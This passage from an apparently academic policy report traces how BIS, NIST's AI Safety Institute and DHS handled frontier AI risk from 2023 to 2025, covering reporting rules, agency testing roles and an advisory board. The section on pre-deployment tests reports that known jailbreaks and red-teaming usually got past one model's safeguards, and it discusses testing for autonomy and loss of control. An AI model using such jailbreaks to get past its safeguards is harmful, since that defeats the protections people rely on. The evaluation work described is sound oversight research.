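The questions would have covered training plans, ownership of model weights, protection against theft, red-team test results, and anything else about safety or national security that BIS thought relevant. BIS would have kept the answers confidential. It did not propose any power to delay or forbid a model's release.

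The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which it thought were above the level of all or virtually all models then in use. It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That is little work for a large technology company, so the paperwork alone can hardly explain the opposition to the rule.

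The choice of statute, the Defense Production Act, was more contentious. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that it caused some controversy. The statute also affected how BIS justified the rule. BIS began with the military's need for AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and argued that the government should know whether American companies could supply it. It then turned to models that might fail in the field or that an enemy might sabotage. Last, BIS raised the possibility that adversaries or terrorists would use a model to develop weapons, and even there it explained that test results would help it judge whether the defense industry needed investment. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), also emphasized "defense-relevant capabilities".

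BIS may have believed these reasons or chosen them because the law required a link to national defense. Either way, it presented frontier risk as an extension of its surveys of military suppliers. It also pointed out that Biden's order dictated much of the information it would collect, which suggests it saw the work as an assignment. It used its discretion mainly on technical matters, such as raising the networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and leaving biological models for a separate survey. It did not ask for a new law, and planned to use an information-gathering programme that OMB had already approved.

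Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, but there was still no final rule when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order that day. This immediately halted the requirements on developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Trump then ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

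Trump had removed the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS's power to collect them came from a 2012 order that he left in place. BIS could have argued for continuing the surveys as part of its ordinary work, though there is no public sign that it did. It had also published another major AI rule in January 2025, on exports of advanced chips and model weights. Three months is a short time to finish a significant rule, so the comparison with the export rule isn't conclusive. But BIS put its effort into its established work, export controls, as mission fit would predict.

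### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's order had also told White House staff to draft a memorandum on AI and national security by 26 July 2024, and he signed it on 24 October. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on widely accepted public benchmarks, replacing the earlier threshold of computing power.

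The memorandum also gave most of the testing a clear lead agency, as the table shows. AISI is NIST's AI Safety Institute.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety, including models that act on their own | AISI | No agency named | AISI to seek tests of at least two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Cyberattack | AISI | NSA, through its AI Security Center | NSA to be able to test by 21 February 2025 |
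| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Energy to seek the ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | AISI | Energy, DHS and AISI to plan jointly | Joint plan by 22 May 2025 |

AISI became the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release. It had to test whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed the development of biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behavior autonomously, or automate the creation of other models with dangerous capabilities. The last two come close to testing for loss of control, a risk Biden had not explicitly assigned in 2023. But no agency had to run classified tests for loss of control, and AISI's tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

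Other agencies had to send AISI their results within 30 days, subject to the rules on secret information. If any of them found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer. This gave AISI, a small unit without regulatory powers, a central position among much larger agencies. But each agency still decided whether a system was fit for its own national security use, and AISI had no say in that decision.

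The memorandum's stated reason for dividing the work was expertise. Agencies outside Commerce were to run classified tests "in appropriate areas of expertise". Secrecy was probably the other reason. Someone testing whether a chatbot could help design a nuclear weapon needs to know which answers are correct, and much of that information is Restricted Data, a legal category covering nuclear weapon design. Energy controls access to it under the Atomic Energy Act. NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks is also largely secret. An unclassified institute could check whether a model knew what was in textbooks, but it would have trouble judging whether the model's answers went beyond them.

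Secrecy does not fully explain why only Energy was assigned nuclear testing. In cybersecurity, AISI was to run the unclassified tests and NSA the classified ones, and the drafters could have split nuclear testing the same way. Instead they expressly excluded nuclear risk from AISI's work and told Energy to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests. One explanation is that unclassified nuclear tests are hard to keep unclassified, because a model might combine public facts into something secret. Another is that Energy wanted no other agency in its field, as autonomy theory would predict. The text does not show which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same wording.

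Departments continued to share chemical and biological testing because none had all the necessary knowledge and facilities. DHS was to supply information about threats and help interpret results, while the Department of Energy had to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests by 21 July 2025. The joint plan also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This was a sensitive point because the United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons.

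### What presidential direction leaves unexplained

Presidential direction explains the timing of the agencies' work well. Before October 2023, the main activity on frontier risk was the White House's negotiation with companies. A year later, four departments had tasks with deadlines. Presidential direction also helps explain why AISI received work on autonomous models, which no agency's traditional mission covered. Assignments could also change with the president. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 put NSA in charge of classified benchmarks and the Treasury in charge of a framework for companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

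Biden's reasons for choosing particular agencies are harder to determine. A White House in a hurry would naturally give each task to the agency that already had the staff, so its choices would look much like what mission fit predicts. NSA's AI Security Center, for example, already existed when Biden gave it the classified cyber tests. The theories differ only over whose preferences produced the result, and neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 memorandum records who asked for what. Departments could bargain, because the order required an interagency process to produce the memorandum. Two senior White House aides oversaw that process, so the president's staff could also overrule a department.

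The Department of Energy gave the clearest public sign of an agency welcoming its part. The day after Biden signed the memorandum, the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) called it a "landmark step" and described the department and the NNSA as leading work on the risks. This is consistent with the department having wanted the task, but a press release is weak evidence that it lobbied for it.

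Other decisions remained with the agencies. Biden made the 2023 order subject to available appropriations, so each department had to decide how hard to press for money. An agency could also do more than he asked. The 2023 order asked NIST only for guidance and related tools, but in August 2024 NIST reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for testing before and after release. In October 2024, Biden told it to pursue such testing.

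None of the memorandum's testing deadlines fell before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Agencies that wanted to drop the work could wait for new instructions. Keeping it would mean persuading President Trump, who had just revoked the order behind it.

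## NIST's AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to January 2025

On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would set up a US AI Safety Institute. NIST had no power to compel companies to cooperate, but by the end of 2024 the institute had tested two leading models before their release and was chairing a taskforce whose members included the Defense Department.

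Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was in Britain that day for an international summit on AI safety. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the lead on AI safety across the government, particularly in evaluating the most advanced models. This was a larger job than Biden's order had given NIST. The specific tasks Commerce listed were more modest: standards for testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and testing environments for researchers. It was not yet clear whether NIST's own staff would test unreleased models.

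Commerce presented the institute as an assignment, made "At the Direction of President Biden". Raimondo said her department was "eager to play its part", and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said she was "thrilled", but officials usually express enthusiasm when a president gives them a new task. Raimondo's earlier work is better evidence of interest. She had taken up frontier risk before the order, when she helped to secure the AI companies' voluntary promises in July 2023, though that work supported a White House project.

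NIST began with familiar work. The day after the announcement, it invited outside organizations to join a consortium, which NIST (2023) described as a core element of the institute. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and companies that use AI. Its working groups covered subjects such as red-teaming and capability evaluation. In remarks for a workshop on 17 November, NIST (2023) presented the institute as building on the AI Risk Management Framework and the working group on generative AI. Raimondo emphasized frontier models more. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, she said in her summit speech that the institute would evaluate their known and emerging risks, and told companies that the government could not do it alone.

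### Leaders and doubts about neutrality

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's director. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes Kelly as a driving force behind the domestic parts of Biden's order. Kelly said her first priority was to carry out the order's tasks, and that she wanted to build the institute into "a long-term asset for the country and the world". The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST, where she had led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework.

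Raimondo named five more leaders in April. The most important for frontier risk was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety. He had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that started one of the first programmes for outside testing of frontier models. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and conduct tests of frontier models for capabilities that threatened national security. His appointment settled a question Commerce had left open in November, whether the institute's own staff would test models. The White House formally told the institute to seek such tests six months later.

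NIST's connections to people worried about AI catastrophe had already drawn objections in Congress. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told aides to the House Science Committee on 2 November 2023 that it planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or public notice. Lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST did not mention the plans at a public session on 17 November or a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. In mid-December, committee members from both parties wrote to NIST to complain.

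The complaint concerned a potential grant to RAND, a think tank with links to the AI industry and to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. The lawmakers cited RAND's work on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. They objected mainly to the procedure, but the complaint was still awkward for an agency whose standing depends on open methods.

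In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and the view that the long-term future should take priority could compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo reportedly ordered the hire.

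The evidence is thin, because the article relies on at least two anonymous sources and describes threats to resign, not actual resignations. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was extremely qualified for the work on biological and nuclear dangers in Biden's order. But he sympathized with the scientists. He said NIST's research had always been methodical and well grounded, but the institute was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". If the report is accurate, some of NIST's career scientists thought frontier risk fit poorly with their mission, while Commerce's political leaders were pressing ahead.

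### Money, buildings and people

NIST was short of money for its existing work before the AI Safety Institute existed. In February 2023 the National Academies found that 63 per cent of the research facilities on NIST's two main campuses did not meet Commerce Department standards, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). The problems included leaks, unreliable power and poor climate control. NIST needed hundreds of millions of dollars a year into the mid-2030s to reverse the decline, according to Physics Today's *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities*, and its base budget was a little over $1 billion.

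A year later a *Washington Post* investigation described black mold, repeated blackouts and understaffing at NIST. Techsooper (2024), relaying the investigation, reported that some internet connections were so weak that employees carried hard drives around the campus. Commerce replied that the AI staff would work in well-equipped offices in Gaithersburg, Rockville and Washington.

The president's request for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, contained nothing for the institute because the White House had written it months before the order. In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, less than 1 per cent of the agency's base budget. The British government had started its own AI safety institute with £100 million. Congress also cut NIST's overall budget that year. Locascio told the House Science Committee in May that she had frozen hiring, reduced the number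 of students and postdoctoral researchers, and trimmed some programmes (AIP, 2024). Raimondo announced new leaders for the institute that spring, while the rest of NIST was shrinking, which may have added to the scientists' unease.

For fiscal 2025 the White House requested much more, about $50 million for the institute and related AI work. In April 2024 technology companies wrote to appropriators to ask for more money for NIST's AI work, citing the *Post*'s findings. Companies do not usually lobby for a larger budget for the agency that examines their products, but this one could not fine them, and its approval might be useful to them. Congress did not pass a full-year budget before Biden left office, and stopgap bills kept spending at about the previous year's level.

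Commerce's leadership announcements list seven senior officials but not the size of the institute's total staff. The institute had too little money for a large staff and relied heavily on experts from other organizations for its tests.

### From guidance to access

In May 2024, Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision during a second international summit, in Seoul. Kelly's team set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, demonstrate and spread safe practices, and support the institutions and communities that work on AI safety. Under the first goal, the institute planned to test advanced models and systems itself. It did not propose to license models, inspect companies or set binding rules.

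The draft guidance that NIST published on 26 July 2024, called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was voluntary too. It was written for developers and dealt with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example by making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. NIST set out seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how people might misuse a model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
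3. Prevent theft of the model.
4. Measure the risk.
5. Manage the risk before releasing the model.
6. Collect information about misuse after release, and respond to it.
7. Be open about the risk.

The draft supplied some of the method missing from the 2023 framework. NIST advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, using less capable models as a guide, and to compare the estimates with limits they had chosen themselves in advance. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before Biden left office, leaving the final version to the next administration.

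On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks and, together with its British counterpart, give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

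The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). NIST also refused to publish them, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" (Nextgov/FCW, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). This was an odd position for a standards agency, since outsiders could not check how long testers would have with a model or whether a company could stop them from publishing their findings.

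Both companies had reason to cooperate, because a voluntary federal tester gave them an alternative to point to when states proposed binding rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reports that the agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a contested California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, saying it was important for such work to happen at the national level. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that renegotiated versions of both agreements were still running in May 2026.

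### What the tests consisted of

The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They had access to each model for a limited period and gave its developer their findings before release. They published the findings after release, on 19 November and 18 December.

The testers used four methods. They asked questions with known answers, gave the models practical tasks on a computer, had experts watch the models at work, and tried to get past the models' safeguards. For the practical tasks they turned each model into an agent, meaning a program that can take a series of actions by itself. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple loop:

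1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of its previous steps.
2. The model replied with an action, such as a command to run.
3. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and added the result to the next message.
4. The loop continued until the model finished or reached its limit.

Staff first ran each test on a practice set of tasks and corrected faults that might make the model look weaker than it was. They also gave the same tests to older models on the market, to judge whether the new one added much to what the public could already do. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

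The table shows the main results from the institutes' two summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
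| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking challenges, a model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. It passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The US institute took its 40 challenges from public competitions. The UK institute had 47, and experts had written 32 of them privately so that the answers were unlikely to be in a model's training data. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

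The scores are noisy. The upgraded Sonnet got 36 per cent on the UK's apprentice tasks in November and 46 per cent in December. The set had shrunk from 14 tasks to 13 by then, so one more solved task would account for the change. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also give two figures for o1 on those tasks, 46 per cent in an opening list and 36 per cent in the detailed results, and the second matches the summary. On the UK's hacking tests, no gap in the table between a new model and its best older rival is large enough to mean much.

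The clearest change was on the public challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any older model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. But no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. When British testers gave Sonnet hints on a harder task with three flaws, it consistently found two of them but could not exploit the cryptographic one. In late 2024, then, the models could do some of a junior hacker's work but little of an expert's.

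For biology, the US institute used five sets of multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark on laboratory research. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well as they did on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences once it had software for handling them. Software also helped o1 on sequences. The British institute published no biology results.

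These questions measured general research skill. The testers did not ask about biological weapons, and said that studies of people working in a laboratory with a model's help would show more about real danger. So the published tests did not show whether either model would help someone make a pathogen, the example of frontier risk that officials raised most often.

In the machine-learning test, agents tried to improve the quality or speed of an existing model, on a scale from no improvement (0 per cent) to the best that humans had managed (100 per cent). The institutes wanted to know whether a model could speed up the development of other AI systems, including dangerous ones. This was the closest they came to testing for loss of human control. They published no test of whether a model would deceive its users or copy itself.

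The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, worked in most cases. The British institute also routinely got past the safeguards. Both said their results were consistent with earlier research on other models. They reported their findings to Anthropic before the release but had no power to delay it, and the agreements, as NIST described them, did not oblige the company to respond.

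The testers acknowledged that they had little time, tried only one basic agent design, and spent far less than a human would have cost, so users might get more out of the models than they had. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and did not have all its safeguards. In both cases the institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They also said that their comparisons between models were not an endorsement.

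All the American institute's main benchmarks were public, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have run the same tests themselves. The government added independence and expertise from its security agencies. For the o1 tests, specialists from NSA and CISA reviewed transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were, and experts from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and DHS helped with biology. The companies used the tests mostly as evidence of openness. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of an effort to work with outside experts, and OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety document on o1 but left out the results.

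### Why NIST chaired the taskforce

On 20 November 2024 Commerce announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with the AI Safety Institute in the chair. The first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office (CDAO) and NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
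- DHS, including CISA
- NIH

The taskforce was to coordinate research and testing on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Members would develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out joint red-teaming exercises.

NIST was by far the weakest of these agencies in security matters. It chaired the group mainly because Biden's October 2024 memorandum had made the institute the government's main contact with AI companies. By then it also had agreements giving it access to unreleased models, which the other agencies needed. The companies may have found it easier to give early access to an agency that could neither punish them nor use their models in war, although neither Commerce nor the companies gave that as the reason.

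Chairing the taskforce gave NIST little authority over the other members. Each agency kept its own classified work, and nuclear testing remained with the Energy Department. The larger agencies therefore gave up almost nothing by letting a small institute run the meetings, and gained a way to see what it learned from the companies.

Commerce announced the taskforce just before the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco. Three members of the network, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, had already run a joint exercise in October and November 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three standard benchmarks. NIST explained that the purpose was to learn to run tests together, and the members knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

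### The bills that failed

Because no statute established the institute, a future commerce secretary could close or rename it by order. Two bipartisan bills would have changed that. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 with three colleagues, two of them Republicans, and the committee approved it in July. In September the House Science Committee approved Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). Both bills would have authorized a body at NIST to do research and develop voluntary standards, but not to block a model's release.

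In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged congressional leaders to make the institute permanent before the end of the year. Neither of the two bills that would have done so reached a vote in the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

Neither bill got a floor vote, so the reasons they failed have to be inferred from the timing and the politics. The committees finished late in an election year, and the two texts would still have needed reconciling. Even the names differed, as the House version dropped the word "safety" and called the body a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The best remaining chance was to attach one of the bills to legislation that had to pass in December, such as the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders did not.

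The November election then removed much of the reason to pass the bills quickly. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, which had led to the institute's creation. Republicans were about to control both chambers, and Ted Cruz, who had objected to the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans who liked the institute could wait and write their own version, and those who disliked it could let the bills expire. This fits Moe's argument, described earlier, that a coalition tries to protect its policies by statute before it loses power. The institute's supporters tried to do this, but they needed Republican votes.

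### Did NIST seek the role?

NIST did not publicly ask for responsibility for frontier models before October 2023, and the institute began as an assignment. But from early 2024 the institute's leaders did more than Biden's order required. They hired someone to test frontier models and secured access to the models before the White House asked for such tests, which counts as a claim by the standard set at the start of this report.

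It is harder to decide whether the claim was NIST's or the White House's. The people who expanded NIST's role were close to the White House. Kelly had helped write the order she then carried out, and Raimondo was in Biden's cabinet. The only reported resistance came from career staff. Presidential direction therefore explains more than it appears to from the dates alone, because the White House did not need to order the agreements if the institute's director already knew what the president's advisers wanted.

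Bureau-shaping theory also fits this case well. The institute's leaders got to work on research and international summits and to deal directly with the most prominent AI companies. They also agreed to chair a national security taskforce, a prestigious task outside measurement science. Mission fit predicts that a standards agency would decline such a task. But the memorandum had made the institute the natural chair, so its acceptance is weaker evidence than an unprompted bid would have been. Mission fit better explains why NIST worked through a consortium, voluntary guidance and published test methods.

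The evidence for the budget-maximizing theory is mixed. The White House sought a large increase and NIST's director argued for more AI funding, as the theory predicts. But the institute took on pre-deployment testing with no more than $10 million, before Congress had acted on the larger request. Niskanen's officials might do that to create demand for a bigger budget, but money does not appear to have been the condition for taking the work. Wilson's autonomy theory has the least support, because almost everything the institute did depended on the companies' consent, the British institute or experts from other agencies.

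Carpenter's reputation theory predicts that NIST would refuse regulatory tasks to protect its neutrality, but there is no public record of anyone offering it one. Commerce gave the compulsory reporting scheme to its export-control bureau, in line with that bureau's existing powers, so NIST never had to refuse it. The institute acted as the theory predicts in the work it did control. It published its methods and comparisons but refused to judge whether a model was safe, even after finding that Sonnet's safeguards usually failed against known attacks.

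Other choices put that reputation at risk. NIST planned research grants without an open competition and kept its agreements with the companies secret. Raimondo hired a head of AI safety whose views some scientists reportedly distrusted. An agency that cared most about looking neutral would probably have avoided all three. Raimondo and Kelly seem to have cared more about quick access to frontier models, and to have relied on NIST's name to make the work acceptable.

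## The Department of Homeland Security and its AI board, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, leaders of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) mostly worked on using AI inside the department and on helping the operators of power grids, pipelines and airlines adopt it safely. Yet DHS looked better placed than NIST to take on frontier risk, because it had both a cybersecurity agency, CISA, and an office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

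### The task force and CISA's roadmap

Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, created an AI Task Force by memorandum on 20 April 2023, six months before President Biden's order. No earlier order is known to have required it, so it counts as a claim, but mainly a claim to use AI. Mayorkas wanted the group to "drive specific applications of AI" for the department's missions (Kasperowicz, 2023). MeriTalk lists its subjects as detecting fentanyl shipments, improving forensic tools for child abuse cases, protecting supply chains, and assessing AI's effect on critical infrastructure. Its first products were two internal policies, which DHS (2023) announced in September. One covered how the department's components buy and use AI, and the other covered facial recognition.

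In May a House subcommittee wrote to Mayorkas that the task force would complicate an "already fragmented approach" to AI, and called for a unified approach that would complement NIST's risk framework (House Oversight Committee, 2023). DHS therefore had early notice that some members of Congress did not want another department setting AI policy.

CISA published its own AI roadmap that November, two weeks after Biden's order, combining tasks from the order with others it had chosen. CISA (2023) started from the view that AI systems are software, and that established security practices still apply to them. It organized its plans into five lines of effort:

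- Use AI in CISA's own cyber defense, with oversight.
- Help agencies, companies and local governments adopt AI systems that are secure by design.
- Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI.
- Work with other agencies, foreign governments and the public.
- Recruit and train staff with AI expertise.

The third line came closest to frontier risk. CISA planned to have an existing working group of technology companies advise on AI security, and to bring AI providers together in a new effort, JCDC.AI, to share information about threats. It proposed to measure progress by the number of its publications and engagements, which could increase even if no power company became safer. CISA called its measures provisional and admitted that good ones were hard to find.

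CISA wanted to write guidance on red-teaming AI software and to fit AI flaws into the process researchers already use to report software vulnerabilities. It did not plan to test frontier models before release. It treated a model as a product that someone might attack or a tool that might help an attacker. Its roadmap did not cover models that escape human control.

### A board without powers

On 26 April 2024 Mayorkas announced the AI Safety and Security Board, the advisory body on critical infrastructure that Biden had ordered. DHS's legal notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary create advisory committees and exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The latter act generally requires committees to announce their meetings, hold them in public and release their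 papers. Mayorkas exempted the board, citing the sensitivity of the subject, so that it could meet in private.

The secretary chaired the board without a vote. He could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms and dismiss any of them at will. Members represented their organizations rather than serving as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. Sam Altman could therefore advise the government on AI while representing OpenAI.

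The board's duties were "solely advisory". It could collect information and make recommendations to the secretary, but it had no authority to write rules, inspect companies or require access to a model. It also had little protection from a change of administration. The secretary had to decide every two years whether to extend it, and DHS ended it in January 2025, before the first two years had passed.

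Mayorkas appointed 22 members, all but a few of them heads of their organizations.

| Type | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computing companies | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco and Adobe | 10 |
| Other companies | Chief executives of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman | 3 |
| Public officials | Governor of Maryland, mayor of Seattle, director of the White House science office | 3 |
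| Civil rights and civil liberties groups | Leaders of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the Center for Democracy and Technology | 3 |
| Researchers | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI) | 3 |

Company executives held 13 of the board's 22 seats, but infrastructure operators, whom the board was supposed to help, held few. No member ran an electric utility, a water system, a bank or a hospital, although Mayorkas named energy, utilities and financial services among the sectors the board would protect.

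Mayorkas told journalists that the AI board would not "be focused on theory" and promised "practical solutions" (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). When a reporter asked about automated calls that had imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, he replied that such incidents were the reason for the board, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder, CEOs of Microsoft, Nvidia*.

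The board first met in early May and planned to meet every quarter. At a security conference the next day, Mayorkas said the board stood out for its focus on critical infrastructure and the "practical application of AI". GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* also quotes him as saying that members regarded civil rights as part of safety. He never said that catastrophic risks were unreal. Two of the members, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They could have advised Mayorkas on frontier risk, but he asked the board about critical infrastructure instead.

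### Objections to the membership

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the large AI companies, said of the list, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." The Stack, which reported her remark, noted that academics who had criticized these companies were absent and doubted that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend substantial limits on its use.

Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni, had a narrower objection. He thought the board could be useful for sharing information but saw a conflict of interest over open models, which anyone can download and run. He said in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that companies selling access to closed models could recommend against open ones "for ‘safety reasons’" and gain customers as a result. Meta, then the most prominent American developer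 of open models, had no seat. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies.

Mayorkas answered that the board needed the "key developers" of such a powerful technology. This is a good reason to include Altman or Amodei, but a weaker one for giving technology companies ten seats. It also does not address Thacker's point, since Meta was a key developer too. The board had no authority, which limited the harm that a conflict of interest could do, but its advice could still influence what regulators and courts came to regard as reasonable conduct.

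### What the framework asked for

The board's main product, DHS's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), appeared on 14 November 2024, nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, board members had concluded that organizations needed clearer guidance on who was responsible for what. The framework divided responsibilities among five groups.

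| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers; control access to systems; protect data centres; watch for unusual activity and provide ways to report it |
| Model developers | Build in security from the start; evaluate models for dangerous capabilities; test for bias and failures; support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure |
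| Infrastructure owners and operators | Account for AI in cybersecurity; protect customer data; tell the public how they use AI; monitor performance and share the results |
| Civil society, including universities and consumer advocates | Help to write standards; research ways of evaluating AI in infrastructure; help to decide which values and safeguards matter |
| Government | Use AI responsibly; support research; advance safety through law and regulation; cooperate with other countries |

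All of this was voluntary. In an announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, DHS described the framework as developed "by and for" the organizations it covered. Morrison Foerster (2025) welcomed the framework as more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance. An electricity company buying an AI product could use it to decide what to ask the seller and to identify which problems it must handle itself.

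The framework's requests to developers cover frontier risk. For example, evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities might show that the model can plan a cyberattack on a power grid. But the leading developers had already promised the White House more specific tests in July 2023, and two of them had since given the AI Safety Institute access to their new models. The framework made these promises part of a wider scheme for infrastructure but gave DHS no way to check whether companies kept them.

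### Risk assessments that did not measure risk

DHS had weak evidence for some of its earlier guidance. Biden's order required the agency in charge of each infrastructure sector, such as the Energy Department for electricity and the Treasury for banking, to assess AI risks there and report to DHS by January 2024. CISA combined the results, and DHS drew on them in the safety guidelines it issued to operators in April. IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* quotes CISA's director, Jen Easterly, calling the work the first cross-sector analysis of its kind.

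The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the assessments in December 2024. GAO checked whether each assessment documented a method, identified uses of AI, identified risks, evaluated the level of each risk, identified ways to reduce the risks, and matched those measures to the risks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that no assessment did all six. None fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both the size of a harm and its probability.

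DHS was partly to blame because its instructions had not told agencies to measure both. The agencies also had only 90 days. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found gaps in it too and recommended that DHS fill them quickly.

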